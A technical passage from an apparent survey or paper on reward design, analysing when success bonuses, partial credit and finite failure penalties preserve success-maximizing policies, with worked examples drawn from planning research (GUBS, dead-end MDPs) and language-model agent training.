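*EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method of Mirchandani and colleagues, replacing the simpler instructions with questions made by hiding words in the goal. The agent earns a bonus when a separately trained model can work out a hidden word from what the agent has done so far. *EAGER* cancels the bonuses on success, limits λ in the same way, and also claims policy invariance, citing Mirchandani and colleagues for the proof. That proof does not cover *EAGER*'s formal setting, where transitions are random and the agent sees only part of the state.

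The proof has a separate problem when agents see only part of their surroundings. Mirchandani and colleagues also test such agents, and they say that extending their formal setting to this case is straightforward. But the proof uses a policy that always takes the shortest route as its standard of comparison, and there may be no such policy when an agent can't see the red ball and has to search for it.

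### How certainty gets lost

Ma and colleagues argue that their training tasks meet the condition of Proposition 3, because AppWorld is deterministic and supplies a reference solution for every task. An unrestricted policy could therefore always succeed by memorizing one list of actions per task. But training is limited to policies that one language model can carry out within fixed limits, and p* may be below 1 for those.

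One reason is that some information is hidden from the agent. The agent can often look it up, but each lookup uses a turn without adding to progress, and an attempt ends after 50 turns. A policy that checks everything may run out of turns, and one that guesses will sometimes be wrong. A reference solution has neither problem, because its author already knew what the lookups would return.

The same network also has to perform many tasks. Ma and colleagues train on 90 at once, and a change that helps with one task may hurt another. Suppose a small network could learn to complete either of two equally common tasks reliably, but not both. One setting of the network always completes the first task and makes no progress on the second. It succeeds on 50% of attempts overall and scores 0.75 on average with c = 0.5. Another setting completes the first task 90% of the time, makes no progress when it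 fails, and always gets 80% of the way through the second. It succeeds on only 45% of attempts but scores 0.875. For each task, some setting of the network always completes it, so Proposition 3 holds for each task separately, but it does not hold for the average over both, which training maximizes.

Sampling can also cause failures. Ma and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.0, so the model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from its full range of predictions, and any token could appear, including one that ruins the attempt. If the chance of a fatal slip is one in a million per token, an attempt of 30,000 tokens, about the longest their settings allow, still fails about 3% of the time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, would remove these slips, but training needs varied attempts to compare.

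Finally, a model may be unable to complete a task within its limits even when nothing is random or hidden. Hu and colleagues build their tasks so that the files the agent receives fully determine the right answer. Before training, their 27-billion-parameter model solved about 3% of the tasks, and 52% of its attempts ran out of space for text before submitting anything. On a sample of these tasks, a stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, succeeded in 29% of its attempts and solved 40% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. The two figures would be equal if it solved each task either every time or never, so its success on some tasks must have varied between attempts.

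Because of the limits, a model can even finish the work and still fail. In one group of eight attempts at a database task, the trained 27-billion-parameter model ran out of space five times and submitted incomplete work twice. In the remaining attempt, it built the whole database correctly but never submitted it. Hu and colleagues count that last attempt as a failure with full progress, which earns 0.25.

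## The margin needed between two policies

The thresholds in the earlier examples, such as K = 8 for the speed bonus, depended on each policy's average auxiliary score. A designer who has to fix a score before training does not know these averages, but can use the formula to find the range of scores that a success or a failure can receive. From these ranges and the success probabilities of two policies, the designer can calculate how large the separation gap must be for the more reliable policy to score higher, whatever auxiliary scores the policies earn.

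### Worst scores against best scores

One policy succeeds with the best achievable probability p*, and another succeeds with a lower probability p. To be safe, we assume the worst case for the better policy. Its successes all get the lowest score any success can get, and its failures all get the lowest score any failure can get. The other policy's successes and failures all get the highest scores possible for each.

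Adding a constant to every score changes no comparison, so let the best failure score 0. The worst success then scores G, the best success scores G + w_S, and the worst failure scores −w_F. The two expected scores are

better policy: p* × G − (1 − p*) × w_F

less reliable policy: p × (G + w_S)

and the better policy scores higher exactly when

G(p* − p) > p·w_S + (1 − p*)·w_F.

Each term corresponds to a share of the attempts. Suppose each policy makes 100 attempts, with p* = 90% and p = 80%. If we list each policy's successes first and pair the attempts in order, both policies succeed in 80 pairs, only the better policy succeeds in the next 10, and both fail in the last 10.

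| Share of attempts | Better policy | Less reliable policy | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Worst success | Best success | w_S in favor of the less reliable policy |
| p* − p | Worst success | Best failure | G in favor of the better policy |
| 1 − p* | Worst failure | Best failure | w_F in favor of the less reliable policy |

The gap G therefore counts only on attempts where the outcomes differ, while the spreads count on all the others. If the outcomes differ on one attempt in a hundred, G has to exceed the sum of the spreads on the other 99.

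A designer who knows only the ranges and the two probabilities cannot use a weaker condition, because whenever the inequality fails, there is a task in which the less reliable policy scores at least as high. In this task, one action leads to the worst success with probability p* and otherwise to the worst failure, and the other leads to the best success with probability p and otherwise to the best failure. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, the policies tie, so a policy that maximizes the score may be the less reliable one, and invariance fails.

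When p* = 1, the better policy never fails, so the w_F term disappears. If all successes also score the same, the right-hand side is zero and any positive gap is enough, as the earlier result for equal successes showed.

As p approaches p*, the left-hand side shrinks toward zero, but the right-hand side does not unless the spreads are zero. More generally, only a score with two values, one for every success and a lower one for every failure, guarantees for all possible plans that a higher probability of success means a higher expected score (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998, *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*).

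Haddawy and Hanks also compare one plan's worst case with another's best case to save computation. A planner can discard an unfinished plan if its best completion would score below another plan's worst completion. For goals with deadlines, they calculate how likely the more promising plan must be to reach a good result before the planner can safely discard the other. The inequality above applies the same method to finished policies, with success and failure as the only two classes of outcome.

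Multiplying all scores by the same number scales both sides of the inequality equally, so only the gap's size relative to the spreads matters. This is why a reward of 1,000 for success could not offset discounting. The inequality also reproduces the thresholds in the example from Littman and colleagues, where an agent could bump into a table or gamble on avoiding it. There the gap is 0.8r and the failure spread is 0.64 + 3.2r, where r is the penalty for each step in a bad state. With a 10% chance of slipping, the inequality becomes 0.72r > 0.064 + 0.32r, which holds for r above 0.16. With a 30% chance, it becomes 0.56r > 0.192 + 0.96r, which no positive r satisfies.

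Liu and Xie's score for mathematical reasoning has a gap of 0.15, a success spread of 2.70 and a failure spread of 1.45. Protecting a policy that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time would take a gap of

(0.85 × 2.70 + 0.10 × 1.45) ÷ 0.05 = 48.8,

more than 300 times the actual gap. The real responses of a model probably do not reach both ends of these ranges, so a smaller gap may work in practice. But the trajectory ranking alone gives no reason to expect that a gap of 0.15 will.

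### Three common kinds of score

The general condition becomes simpler for particular scores.

| Score | Successes | Failures | G | w_S | w_F | The better policy always scores higher when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for successes only | K to K + 1 | 0 | K | 1 | 0 | K > p/(p* − p) |
| Auxiliary score for all trajectories | K to K + 1 | 0 to 1 | K − 1 | 1 | 1 | K > 1/(p* − p) |
| Partial credit, all successes equal | 1 + c | 0 to c | 1 | 0 | c | c < (p* − p)/(1 − p*) |

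When only successes receive a bonus, the condition is K(p* − p) > p. Dividing by p* − p gives K > p/(p* − p), as in the table.

When every trajectory can earn the auxiliary score, the condition is

(K − 1)(p* − p) > p + (1 − p*).

The right-hand side equals 1 − (p* − p). Adding p* − p to both sides gives K(p* − p) > 1. The same condition follows from the expected score. The better policy gains K(p* − p) from its extra successes, and the other policy can gain at most 1 in average auxiliary score, because that score lies between 0 and 1.

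With partial credit, the condition is p* − p > c(1 − p*). As p* approaches 1, the limit on c grows without bound because the better policy has fewer failures on which to lose partial credit. At p* = 1, c is unrestricted, which agrees with the proof by Ma and colleagues that partial credit is harmless when some policy can complete the task with certainty.

The table below compares these conditions with the exact thresholds from the earlier examples.

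| Example | p* | p | Threshold from the ranges | Exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bonus for successes | 0.9 | 0.8 | K > 8 | K > 8 |
| Giving up | 0.05 | 0 | K > 20 | K > 20 |
| Delivery robot | 1 | 0.8 | K > 4 | K > 3.5 |
| Partial credit | 0.5 | 0.4 | c < 0.2 | c < 0.227 |

The speed bonus and giving-up examples were worst cases, since the better policy earned no auxiliary score and the other earned the maximum. The robot example needs a slightly smaller K than the table of conditions requires, because even a late arrival earns 0.1, so the success spread is 0.9 instead of 1. In the partial credit example, the less reliable policy completed only 90% of the task when it failed, so it never earned the most credit a failure can get.

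The required weight K rises as the policies' success rates get closer. If every trajectory can earn the auxiliary score, K must exceed 10 to guarantee that the policy with the higher success rate scores higher when the rates differ by 10 percentage points, 100 when they differ by one point, and 1,000 when they differ by a tenth of a point. Ranking every successful trajectory above every failed one requires only a K above 1, regardless of the difference in success rates.

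When only successes can earn the auxiliary score, the required weight K depends on the relative difference between the two policies' success probabilities. Choosing correctly between 90% and 89% requires K above 89, but choosing correctly between 10% and 9% requires only K above 9. The gap is one percentage point in both cases, but a policy that succeeds on 9% of attempts can earn the auxiliary score only on those attempts. If failures can earn it too, both cases require K above 100.

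### GUBS and the river

Planning researchers arrived at the condition for successes-only bonuses by asking how to compare policies when none is certain to reach the goal. Freire and Delgado argue that a planner should accept a slightly higher risk of failure if it greatly reduces the cost. They propose a criterion called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics) to make this tradeoff follow from stated preferences.

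They start with preferences over histories, which here are trajectories with a cost for each action. A decision-maker prioritizes goals if it prefers any history that reaches the goal to any history that does not, whatever the two cost, and prefers the cheaper of two histories that both reach it. This is the trajectory ranking, with a preference for lower cost among successes. To extend it to policies, they score each history by

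U = u(total cost) + K_g if it reaches the goal,

and score a policy by its expected utility. K_g is the success weight K, and u, which turns cost into utility, is the auxiliary score.

Their Theorem 6 gives three conditions that guarantee the priority of goals. The function u must stay between a lowest value U_min and a highest value U_max, it must fall strictly as cost rises, and K_g must exceed U_max − U_min. A history that reaches the goal then scores at least U_min + K_g, which is more than U_max, the most a failure can score. K_g is the same for every history that reaches the goal, so the cheaper of two such histories scores higher. The conditions do not depend on the planning problem, so a designer can satisfy them without knowing anything about it.

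Theorem 7 concerns policies. If one policy reaches the goal with probability p* and another with a lower probability p, the less reliable one can score higher only if

p/p* > K_g/(K_g + U_max − U_min).

The proof compares a worst case with a best case. The more reliable policy scores at least U_min + K_g × p*. The other scores most when every success costs almost nothing, which gives at most

p × U_max + (1 − p) × U_min + K_g × p.

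Requiring this upper limit to exceed the lower one and rearranging gives the ratio. When u runs from 0 to 1, the ratio is K/(K + 1), and p/p* exceeds it exactly when K < p/(p* − p). This is necessary but not sufficient for the less reliable policy to score higher, since that policy must also be efficient enough to make up for its extra failures.

In their example, one policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at an average cost of 1,000, and another reaches it with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If u has a range of 1, any K_g above 89 guarantees that the more reliable policy scores higher, whatever the two policies cost.

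Corollary 1 applies the theorem to K_g = U_max − U_min, the weight at which every success begins to rank above every failure. If some policy is certain to reach the goal, the policy with the highest expected utility must then reach it at least half the time. So a designer who sets K_g only just high enough for this ranking may lose up to half of all successes.

In the river problem described earlier, where an agent can walk to a bridge or swim above a waterfall, the actual loss was much smaller than Corollary 1 allows. Freire and Delgado used a grid 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a 40%, 60% or 80% chance that the current would carry a swimmer one square downstream instead of in the chosen direction. Their utility for cost was u = e^(−0.1 × cost), which falls from 1 at zero cost toward 0 as cost grows, so K_g = 1 is the minimal margin. With this margin, Corollary 1 guaranteed only a 50%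 chance of crossing, but the best policies crossed with a probability above 96%.

The shape of u probably explains much of the difference. A crossing in 20 moves earns an auxiliary score of 0.14, one in 40 moves earns 0.02, and the 201-move walk over the bridge earns almost nothing. At K = 1, an agent choosing between the bridge and a 40-move crossing should accept at most about a 1.8% chance of drowning. A very quick crossing would justify a much larger risk, but it must start close to the waterfall. The theorem allows for a policy that collects the full auxiliary score on every success, but no policy in the river can do that.

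Freire and colleagues later removed the certain option by giving the agent a 1% chance of falling in whenever it moved along the bank. They kept K_g = 1 and the utility function unchanged, and compared the best GUBS policy with one that first maximizes the probability of success and uses cost only to choose among equally reliable policies.

| River length | Policy | Success probability | Average cost of a success |
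|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Success first | 92.1% | 47.8 |
| 50 | GUBS, K_g = 1 | 91.7% | 38.7 |
| 100 | Success first | 96.1% | 94.0 |
| 100 | GUBS, K_g = 1 | 95.9% | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the GUBS policy succeeded 0.2 percentage points less often and reduced the average cost by about a third. Theorem 7 guaranteed it a success probability of only about 48%. The river experiments show that the minimal margin can work well when the quickest attempts are very risky. They provide little evidence about tasks in which a policy can collect most of the auxiliary score while failing only somewhat more often, as the robot could with its shortcut.

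### When failures can score well

Theorem 7 assumes that every failure gets the lowest utility, U_min. This is reasonable in Freire and Delgado's setting, where an agent that never reaches the goal accumulates infinite cost. Crispino's master's dissertation on GUBS, *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca* (2023), makes the assumption explicit. It requires every action outside the goal to have a positive cost, and it extends the definition of goal priority so that the decision-maker is indifferent between any two failures.

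With this assumption, Crispino proves that for any success weight K_g above 0, a policy with some chance of reaching the goal scores higher than a policy with none. The proof sets p = 0 in Theorem 7. The ratio p/p* is then 0, which cannot exceed a positive number.

Attempts by language models and robots usually end, and an attempt that ends early may have a low cost. Suppose the agent at the river could end its attempt at once by sitting down on the bank. It would incur no cost, so its utility would be 1. Suppose also that there were no bridge, and that the most reliable crossing worked 90% of the time but took hundreds of moves. That crossing would score about 0.9K, which is 0.945 when K = 1.05, so the agent would score higher by sitting down. Every success would still outscore every failure, but sitting down never succeeds, so the ratio of its success probability to the crossing's would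 be 0. Theorem 7 would have required a ratio above one half.

The general inequality gives the point at which protection against such policies begins. Set p = 0, so that the less reliable policy always fails but gets the highest score for a failure. The better policy is certain to score higher only if G × p* > (1 − p*) × w_F, which means

p* > w_F/(G + w_F).

If the best achievable success probability is no higher than this, a policy that never succeeds may still maximize the expected score, depending on where the scores fall within their ranges.

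| Score | G | w_F | Lowest p* with protection against constant failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for successes only, any K | K | 0 | Anything above 0 |
| Auxiliary score for all trajectories, K = 10 | 9 | 1 | Above 10% |
| Hu and colleagues, partial credit of 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | Above 20% |
| Ma and colleagues, partial credit of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Above 33.3% |
| Liu and Xie | 0.15 | 1.45 | Above 90.6% |

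Under Liu and Xie's weights, for example, a policy that is right 90% of the time but gets the lowest possible score for every answer, right or wrong, averages 0.9 × 1.60 = 1.44. A policy that is always wrong but gets the highest possible score for a wrong answer averages 1.45. No trained model is likely to behave exactly like either, but the comparison shows that the result depends much more on the scores right and wrong answers tend to get than on the ranking.

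The partial credit thresholds matter most for hard tasks. The model that Hu and colleagues trained solved about 3% of its tasks at the start, but whether the thresholds matter depends on the best success probability that training could reach, which nobody knows in advance. On tasks where that probability stays below 20%, their score could in principle favor a policy that makes a lot of progress but never finishes. The progress it would need depends on the competing policy. To beat a policy that succeeds on 3% of attempts and gets 40% of the way on its failures, it would have to complete more than about 54% of each task on average. To beat one that succeeds on 19% of attempts, it would have to complete more than 95%, even if the other policy made no progress on its failures.

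### How much success can be lost

The same inequality can be read in the other direction. Suppose that training finds the policy with the highest expected score, and that its success probability is p. It scores at least as high as the success-maximizing policy, so the inequality cannot hold for this pair. Solving for the difference gives a limit on the loss:

p* − p ≤ (p*·w_S + (1 − p*)·w_F) ÷ (G + w_S).

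If every trajectory can earn the auxiliary score, the loss is at most 1/K. If only successes can earn a bonus, the loss is at most p*/(K + 1). If failures can earn partial credit and all successes score the same, the loss is at most c(1 − p*). All three limits assume that training finds the best policy for the score.

The table gives the largest possible loss, in percentage points, on an easy task and a hard one.

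| K | All trajectories, p* = 90% | Successes only, p* = 90% | All trajectories, p* = 5% | Successes only, p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 (all) | 45 | 5 (all) | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 5 (all) | 0.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.05 |

On the easy task, if K is 10 or more, it makes little difference whether all trajectories receive the auxiliary score or only successful ones. On the hard task with K = 10, however, scoring all trajectories may lead the agent to give up altogether, while scoring only successes can reduce its success rate by at most an eleventh of its value. On hard tasks, withholding the auxiliary score from failures therefore limits the drop in success rate to a fraction of that rate rather than a fixed amount.

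At K = 1, the limit for a score that all trajectories can earn is 100 percentage points, so it rules out no difference in success rate. He and colleagues use this weight when they penalize length. A slightly higher weight restores the strict ranking but helps little. With K = 1.01, a policy that always succeeds and earns no auxiliary score averages 1.01. A policy that succeeds 2% of the time and always earns the full auxiliary score averages more, at 0.02 × 1.01 + 1, or about 1.02.

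The limit for partial credit differs because it depends on how often the best policy fails. When c is 0.5, the value Ma and colleagues use, the loss is at most 5 percentage points if p* is 90% and at most 25 points if p* is 50%. Halving c halves both limits.

Measurements can tighten these limits. For any K, the success lost is at most the gain in average auxiliary score divided by K. Suppose a designer first trains a policy on success alone, and its auxiliary score averages 0.7. No other policy can raise that average by more than 0.3, because the auxiliary score cannot exceed 1. If the first policy is success-maximizing, then with K = 10, adding the auxiliary score can reduce success by at most 3 percentage points instead of 10. If the designer also knows that no policy can average more than 0.8, the limit falls to 1 point.

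### A guarantee for every problem

A designer who reuses one score on many tasks needs a guarantee that does not depend on the task. *GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2023) defines such a guarantee, called α-strong probability-to-goal priority, where α is between 0 and 1. A criterion for comparing policies has this property if, in every problem, it rates one policy at least as high as another only when the first policy's success probability is at least α times the second's. An optimal policy under such a criterion therefore has a success probability of at least α × p*.

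If α is 1, the criterion never ranks a less reliable policy above a more reliable one. This is true of criteria that maximize success first and use cost only to break ties. An α of 0 doesn't rule out any policy, even one that always fails.

For GUBS, the required weight follows from Theorem 7. Crispino shows that the property holds for any α below 1 if

K_g ≥ (U_max − U_min) × α/(1 − α),

which is K ≥ α/(1 − α) when utilities lie between 0 and 1. This is the condition that K/(K + 1) is at least α, solved for K.

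| Share of p* to guarantee, α | Required K |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.8% | 499 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, illustrate the property with a traveler who is at home at 11 a.m. and must be at the airport by 11 p.m. The traveler arrives on time with probability 0.999 by leaving now, 0.998 by leaving in two hours, and 0 by doing nothing. Under a criterion that puts success first, the traveler always leaves now. Under a GUBS criterion with 0.998-strong priority, the traveler may leave at either time, because 0.998/0.999 is about 0.999, which exceeds 0.998, but never does nothing.

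By the formula, 0.998-strong priority requires K to be at least 499. If leaving later earns the full auxiliary score of 1 and leaving now earns none, then at K = 499 leaving later scores 0.998 × 500 = 499.0 and leaving now scores 0.999 × 499 = 498.5, so the traveler waits. Leaving now scores higher only when K exceeds 0.998/0.001 = 998, so the choice of K determines how much reliability the traveler gives up for the two hours.

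Such weights are often higher than a particular problem requires. In an example from Crispino, one policy always reaches the goal at a cost of just over a million, and another has a cost of 1 but fails once in a million attempts. The general condition requires a K of 999,999 to ensure that the certain policy is preferred. With the example's utility function, e^(−0.4 × cost), a K of about 670,000 is enough, because the function assigns a cost of 1 a value of 0.67 rather than the maximum of 1. But selecting the most reliable policy in one problem is not enough for 1-strong priority, which must hold in every problem.

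Discounting offers no comparable guarantee. Crispino proves that no fixed discount factor, and no fixed penalty for abandoning the task, gives α-strong priority for any α above 0. With γ = 0.99, an agent in a dead end with a cost of 1 per step accumulates a total discounted cost of 100. If the only way to reach the goal is a single action that always succeeds but has a cost of 101, going straight to the dead end still has the lower discounted cost.

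The guarantee for GUBS also depends on failures having low utility. If every trajectory can earn the auxiliary score, then for any K there are tasks with a p* below 1/K, and on some of them a policy that never succeeds has the highest expected score. So no finite K gives α-strong priority for any α above 0. A K of 499 still limits the loss in success probability to about 0.2 percentage points, but if the best policy completes a task only once in a thousand attempts, a loss within that limit can eliminate every success.

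## From two policies to all policies

The condition in the previous section compares two policies, but invariance requires the success-maximizing policies to beat every other available policy. When policies can randomize, some of these other policies succeed almost as often as the best ones.

The delivery robot's main road always gets it there, and its shortcut works on 80% of days. If the robot takes the shortcut on a random 1% of days, it succeeds 99.8% of the time, and the condition for a success-only bonus requires K above 0.998/0.002 = 499. If it takes the shortcut on one day in 10,000, the condition requires K above 49,999. The robot can take the shortcut arbitrarily rarely, so no finite K seems large enough.

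### Mixing policies

The condition is stricter than necessary here because it uses only the ranges of the scores. It covers the case where a less reliable policy earns the full speed bonus on every success, but a robot that takes the shortcut on 1% of days arrives early on only 0.8% of days.

Switching from the main road to the shortcut raises the average auxiliary score by 0.7 and lowers the success probability by 0.2. If the robot switches on only 1% of days, both changes are a hundredth as large, so their ratio stays the same. Always taking the main road therefore scores higher whenever K exceeds 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, however rarely the robot would otherwise take the shortcut. At K = 9, taking the shortcut on 1% of days scores 9.089, and always taking the main road scores 9.1.

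A mixture is a policy that picks one of several policies at random and follows it for the whole attempt. Its expected score is a weighted average of those policies' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. It equals the highest only if every policy the mixture might pick has that score. So if all the highest-scoring deterministic policies are success-maximizing, all the highest-scoring mixtures of deterministic policies are too.

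Roche, Watanabe and Chanel use the same fact geometrically in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*. They represent each policy as a point, with its success probability on one axis and a measure of its cost on the other. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the achievable points fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. If the second axis is instead the average auxiliary score, policies with equal combined scores lie on a straight line whose slope depends on K. The highest-scoring line that touches the polygon meets it at a corner, or along an edge if there is a tie. Because the polygon has finitely many corners, some finite K is large enough to select the highest success probability.

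Other policies randomize at every step instead of once at the start. If no state can occur twice in one attempt, this makes no difference, because every run matches what some deterministic policy would have done. If states can recur, a robot that tosses a coin at a junction may turn left on its first visit and right on its second. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state cannot do this, but one that remembers earlier visits can, so the comparison may have to include policies with memory.

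### The next-best deterministic policy

A problem with ten states and two actions in each has 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Because there are finitely many, unless they all succeed with probability p*, there is a highest success probability below p*. Let δ be the difference between the two.

The general inequality has to hold only for the next-best success probability. A policy further down the list is easier to beat, because it loses the separation gap on more attempts and benefits from the success spread on fewer. The conditions for the three common kinds of score become:

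| Score | Sufficient condition for invariance |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary score for all trajectories | K > 1/δ |
| Bonus for successes only | K > (p* − δ)/δ |
| Partial credit: every success scores 1 + c, failures score 0 to c | c < δ/(1 − p*) |

A designer who knows each policy's success probability and average auxiliary score can instead calculate the exact threshold for K. The designer takes the success-maximizing policy with the highest average auxiliary score and compares every less reliable deterministic policy with it, dividing the increase in average auxiliary score by the decrease in success probability. K must exceed the largest of these ratios.

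δ depends on probabilities in the environment that an agent usually has to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) uses δ to prove that, with probability 1, a learning algorithm eventually produces only policies that are most likely to reach a target. The algorithm works in stages and halves its permitted error at each one. Once the error falls below δ, any deterministic policy within it must be optimal, because no deterministic policy has a success probability between the best and the next best. The algorithm runs without a value for δ, which appears only in the proof, but a designer who fixes K before training needs to know δ or at least a lower limit on it.

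### Scores that depend on history

When the auxiliary score is not a sum of per-step scores, the best action can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. Suppose the agent earns a bonus for finishing within ten moves. In the same place, a risk may be worth taking after eight moves but not after fifteen. The comparison therefore has to include policies that take the past into account.

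For scores based on total cost, the list of policies can still be finite. Roche and colleagues prove that the cost so far is the only part of the history that matters for success and cost. If costs are whole numbers and attempts have a fixed budget, the agent can treat each combination of state and cost so far as a separate state. In one of their test problems, this increases the number of states from 1,302 to about 112,000, which makes the list of policies much longer but still finite.

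A longer list can make δ smaller. One example works like a locked door that the agent can open in two ways. A slow key works 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the door as it was. Forcing the door works 60% of the time and otherwise jams it permanently. If the agent has a fixed number of tries, the most reliable policy uses the key on all but the last and then forces the door. The next-best policy forces it one try earlier. With ten tries, δ is about 1.7 percentage points, so K > 1/δ requires a weight above 58. With 50 tries, δ is about 0.025 percentage points, and the required weight rises above 3,900.

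Any K above 25 is enough, whatever the number of tries. The two policies differ only if the door is still locked when two tries remain. Forcing the door at that point reduces the chance of success from 64% to 60% and can raise the auxiliary score by at most 1. Forcing it earlier reduces the chance of success by at least as much, so a K above 1/0.04 = 25 rules out forcing the door too soon at any stage. A small δ makes a large K necessary only when the less reliable policy gains auxiliary score on many more attempts than it loses.

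### A finite price for failure

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, used penalties to reach a finite threshold of this kind. They studied planning problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. If no policy can be sure of avoiding dead ends, every policy has an infinite expected cost, because failed attempts add costs forever. Expected cost then can't be used to tell which policy is better.

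They proposed two ways to repair the comparison. The first assigns a finite penalty D to failure. In their example, someone remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheap flight can be the sensible choice. The second method treats failure as infinitely bad, as mountaineers might on Everest. It first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, then chooses, among the policies that achieve that maximum, one that minimizes the average cost of successful attempts.

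The finite penalty D corresponds to the success weight K. The agent minimizes its average cost plus D × (1 − p), where p is its probability of success. This is the same as maximizing D × p minus the average cost. The auxiliary score here is the negative of the cost, so it has no lower limit.

If the cost D applied only in dead ends, a state with some chance of reaching the goal could be worse than a dead end. Suppose a state has one action, which costs 0.01 × (D + 1), reaches the goal 1% of the time, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is D + 0.01, which exceeds D however large D is. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D, so no state can cost more than D.

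Their Theorem 7 shows that every problem has a smallest finite penalty, D_thres, above which the finite-penalty model has the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty model. As the penalty D grows, any policy with a lower chance of success than the best infinite-penalty policy eventually has a higher expected cost. Each less reliable deterministic policy has its own break-even penalty, and there are finitely many such policies, so one of these penalties is the largest.

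The theorem is slightly too strong as stated, because the finite-penalty model also counts the costs that failed trajectories incur before they reach a dead end. Suppose that two policies both succeed 55% of the time. The first makes a single attempt that costs 4. The second starts with an attempt that costs 1 and works half the time. If that fails, it makes another that costs 20 and works one time in ten. The second policy's successful trajectories cost 2.8 on average, so the infinite-penalty model ranks it higher. Its average cost over all trajectories is 11, so the finite-penalty model ranks the first policy higher at every large D. The models differ only in how they rank equally reliable policies, so the difference does not affect the success probability.

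Another of their examples has just three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. One action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The other costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time. With D = 4, the risky action costs 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average, so a policy that always succeeds ties with one that succeeds half the time. Other penalties lead to different choices:

| Penalty D | Cheapest policy | Success probability |
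|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Give up at once | 0% |
| Between 2 and 4 | Risky action | 50% |
| Above 4 | Certain action | 100% |

Every success has a cost of at most 3, and every failure has a cost of at least D, the cost of giving up at once. Every success therefore ranks above every failure once D exceeds 3, but taking the risky action still has the lower expected cost until D reaches 4.

A penalty can also be large enough to rank the policies correctly but too small to rank every success above every failure. In an example from Roche and colleagues, a safe route always succeeds at a cost of 20. A risky route succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails at a cost of 5 plus the penalty D. With D = 10, the risky route costs 19 on average, less than the safe route, although it is less reliable and slower when it succeeds. The safe route becomes cheaper on average once D exceeds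 about 11.7, but failures cost more than every success only once D exceeds 20.

### Choosing the penalty

Theorem 7 guarantees that a large enough penalty exists but does not give its value. Kolobov and colleagues wrote that they knew of no principled way to choose D, though they thought it was usually easy to guess by looking at the problem.

They tested such guesses on 21 problems from planning competitions: six from Exploding Blocks World, in which blocks can explode while the agent stacks them, and 15 from a driving task. Most had unavoidable dead ends. In every problem, a penalty of 500 produced a policy that was optimal under both models. They could confirm this because they also solved each problem with the infinite penalty, which took at least ten times as long. The experiment shows that a modest penalty can be enough in problems a person can inspect, but it provides no way to check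 the guess when the infinite-penalty problem is too hard to solve.

A designer might choose an enormous penalty to be safe. When Kolobov and colleagues raised the penalty D from 500 to 500 million, the computation took at most 1.5 times as long. Their software could recognize most dead ends and assign them the full penalty directly. When they turned this off and started every state at an estimated cost of zero, the solution time rose by orders of magnitude. If each step in a dead end has a cost of 1, the planner may have to revise its estimate D times before it reaches the penalty.

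Experiments by Roche and colleagues show how much the choice of penalty can matter. In one, a vehicle crosses a triangular grid, and each move has a 30% chance of causing a flat tire. Spare tires are available along a long route at the border and at some interior locations. They combined a finite penalty with a required minimum probability of success. With a penalty of 50, the policy reached the goal about 94% of the time even when the minimum was only 15%, so the penalty rather than the minimum determined the result. With a penalty of 100, it always reached the goal. The safest policy costs about 47 on average, so a penalty slightly above that was not enough to guarantee success.

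*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) still described the relationship between the penalty and the resulting failure probability as unclear, and set a limit on the failure probability directly instead. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) later derived a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a success probability that the designer requests. Designers who can say what level of reliability is acceptable no longer have to guess the reward, but the level they request may be below the maximum.

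Researchers have also used finite penalties in reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn the environment's probabilities from experience. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) introduced Finite-Penalty Q-learning, which performed significantly better than standard discounting-based methods on navigation and planning tasks with dead ends.

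### No penalty works for every problem

For two given policies, Freire and Delgado calculate a penalty that is certain to be large enough. If the more reliable policy succeeds with probability P and the other with P′, their Theorem 2 requires

D > C/(P − P′),

where C is the average cost of the more reliable policy. That policy costs C + D × (1 − P) in total, and the other costs at least D × (1 − P′), even if everything it does is free. Rearranging gives the condition. In the three-state example, C is 3 and the success probabilities differ by 0.5, so any D above 6 is enough. The exact threshold is 4, because the risky action is not free.

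C has to be the average cost of all attempts, excluding the penalty. Freire and Delgado average over successful attempts only, and their proof assumes that failures cost no more than that average, again excluding the penalty. The last-resort policy violates this assumption, since its successes cost 2.8 on average and its failures cost 21. The argument doesn't need the assumption if C is the average over all attempts.

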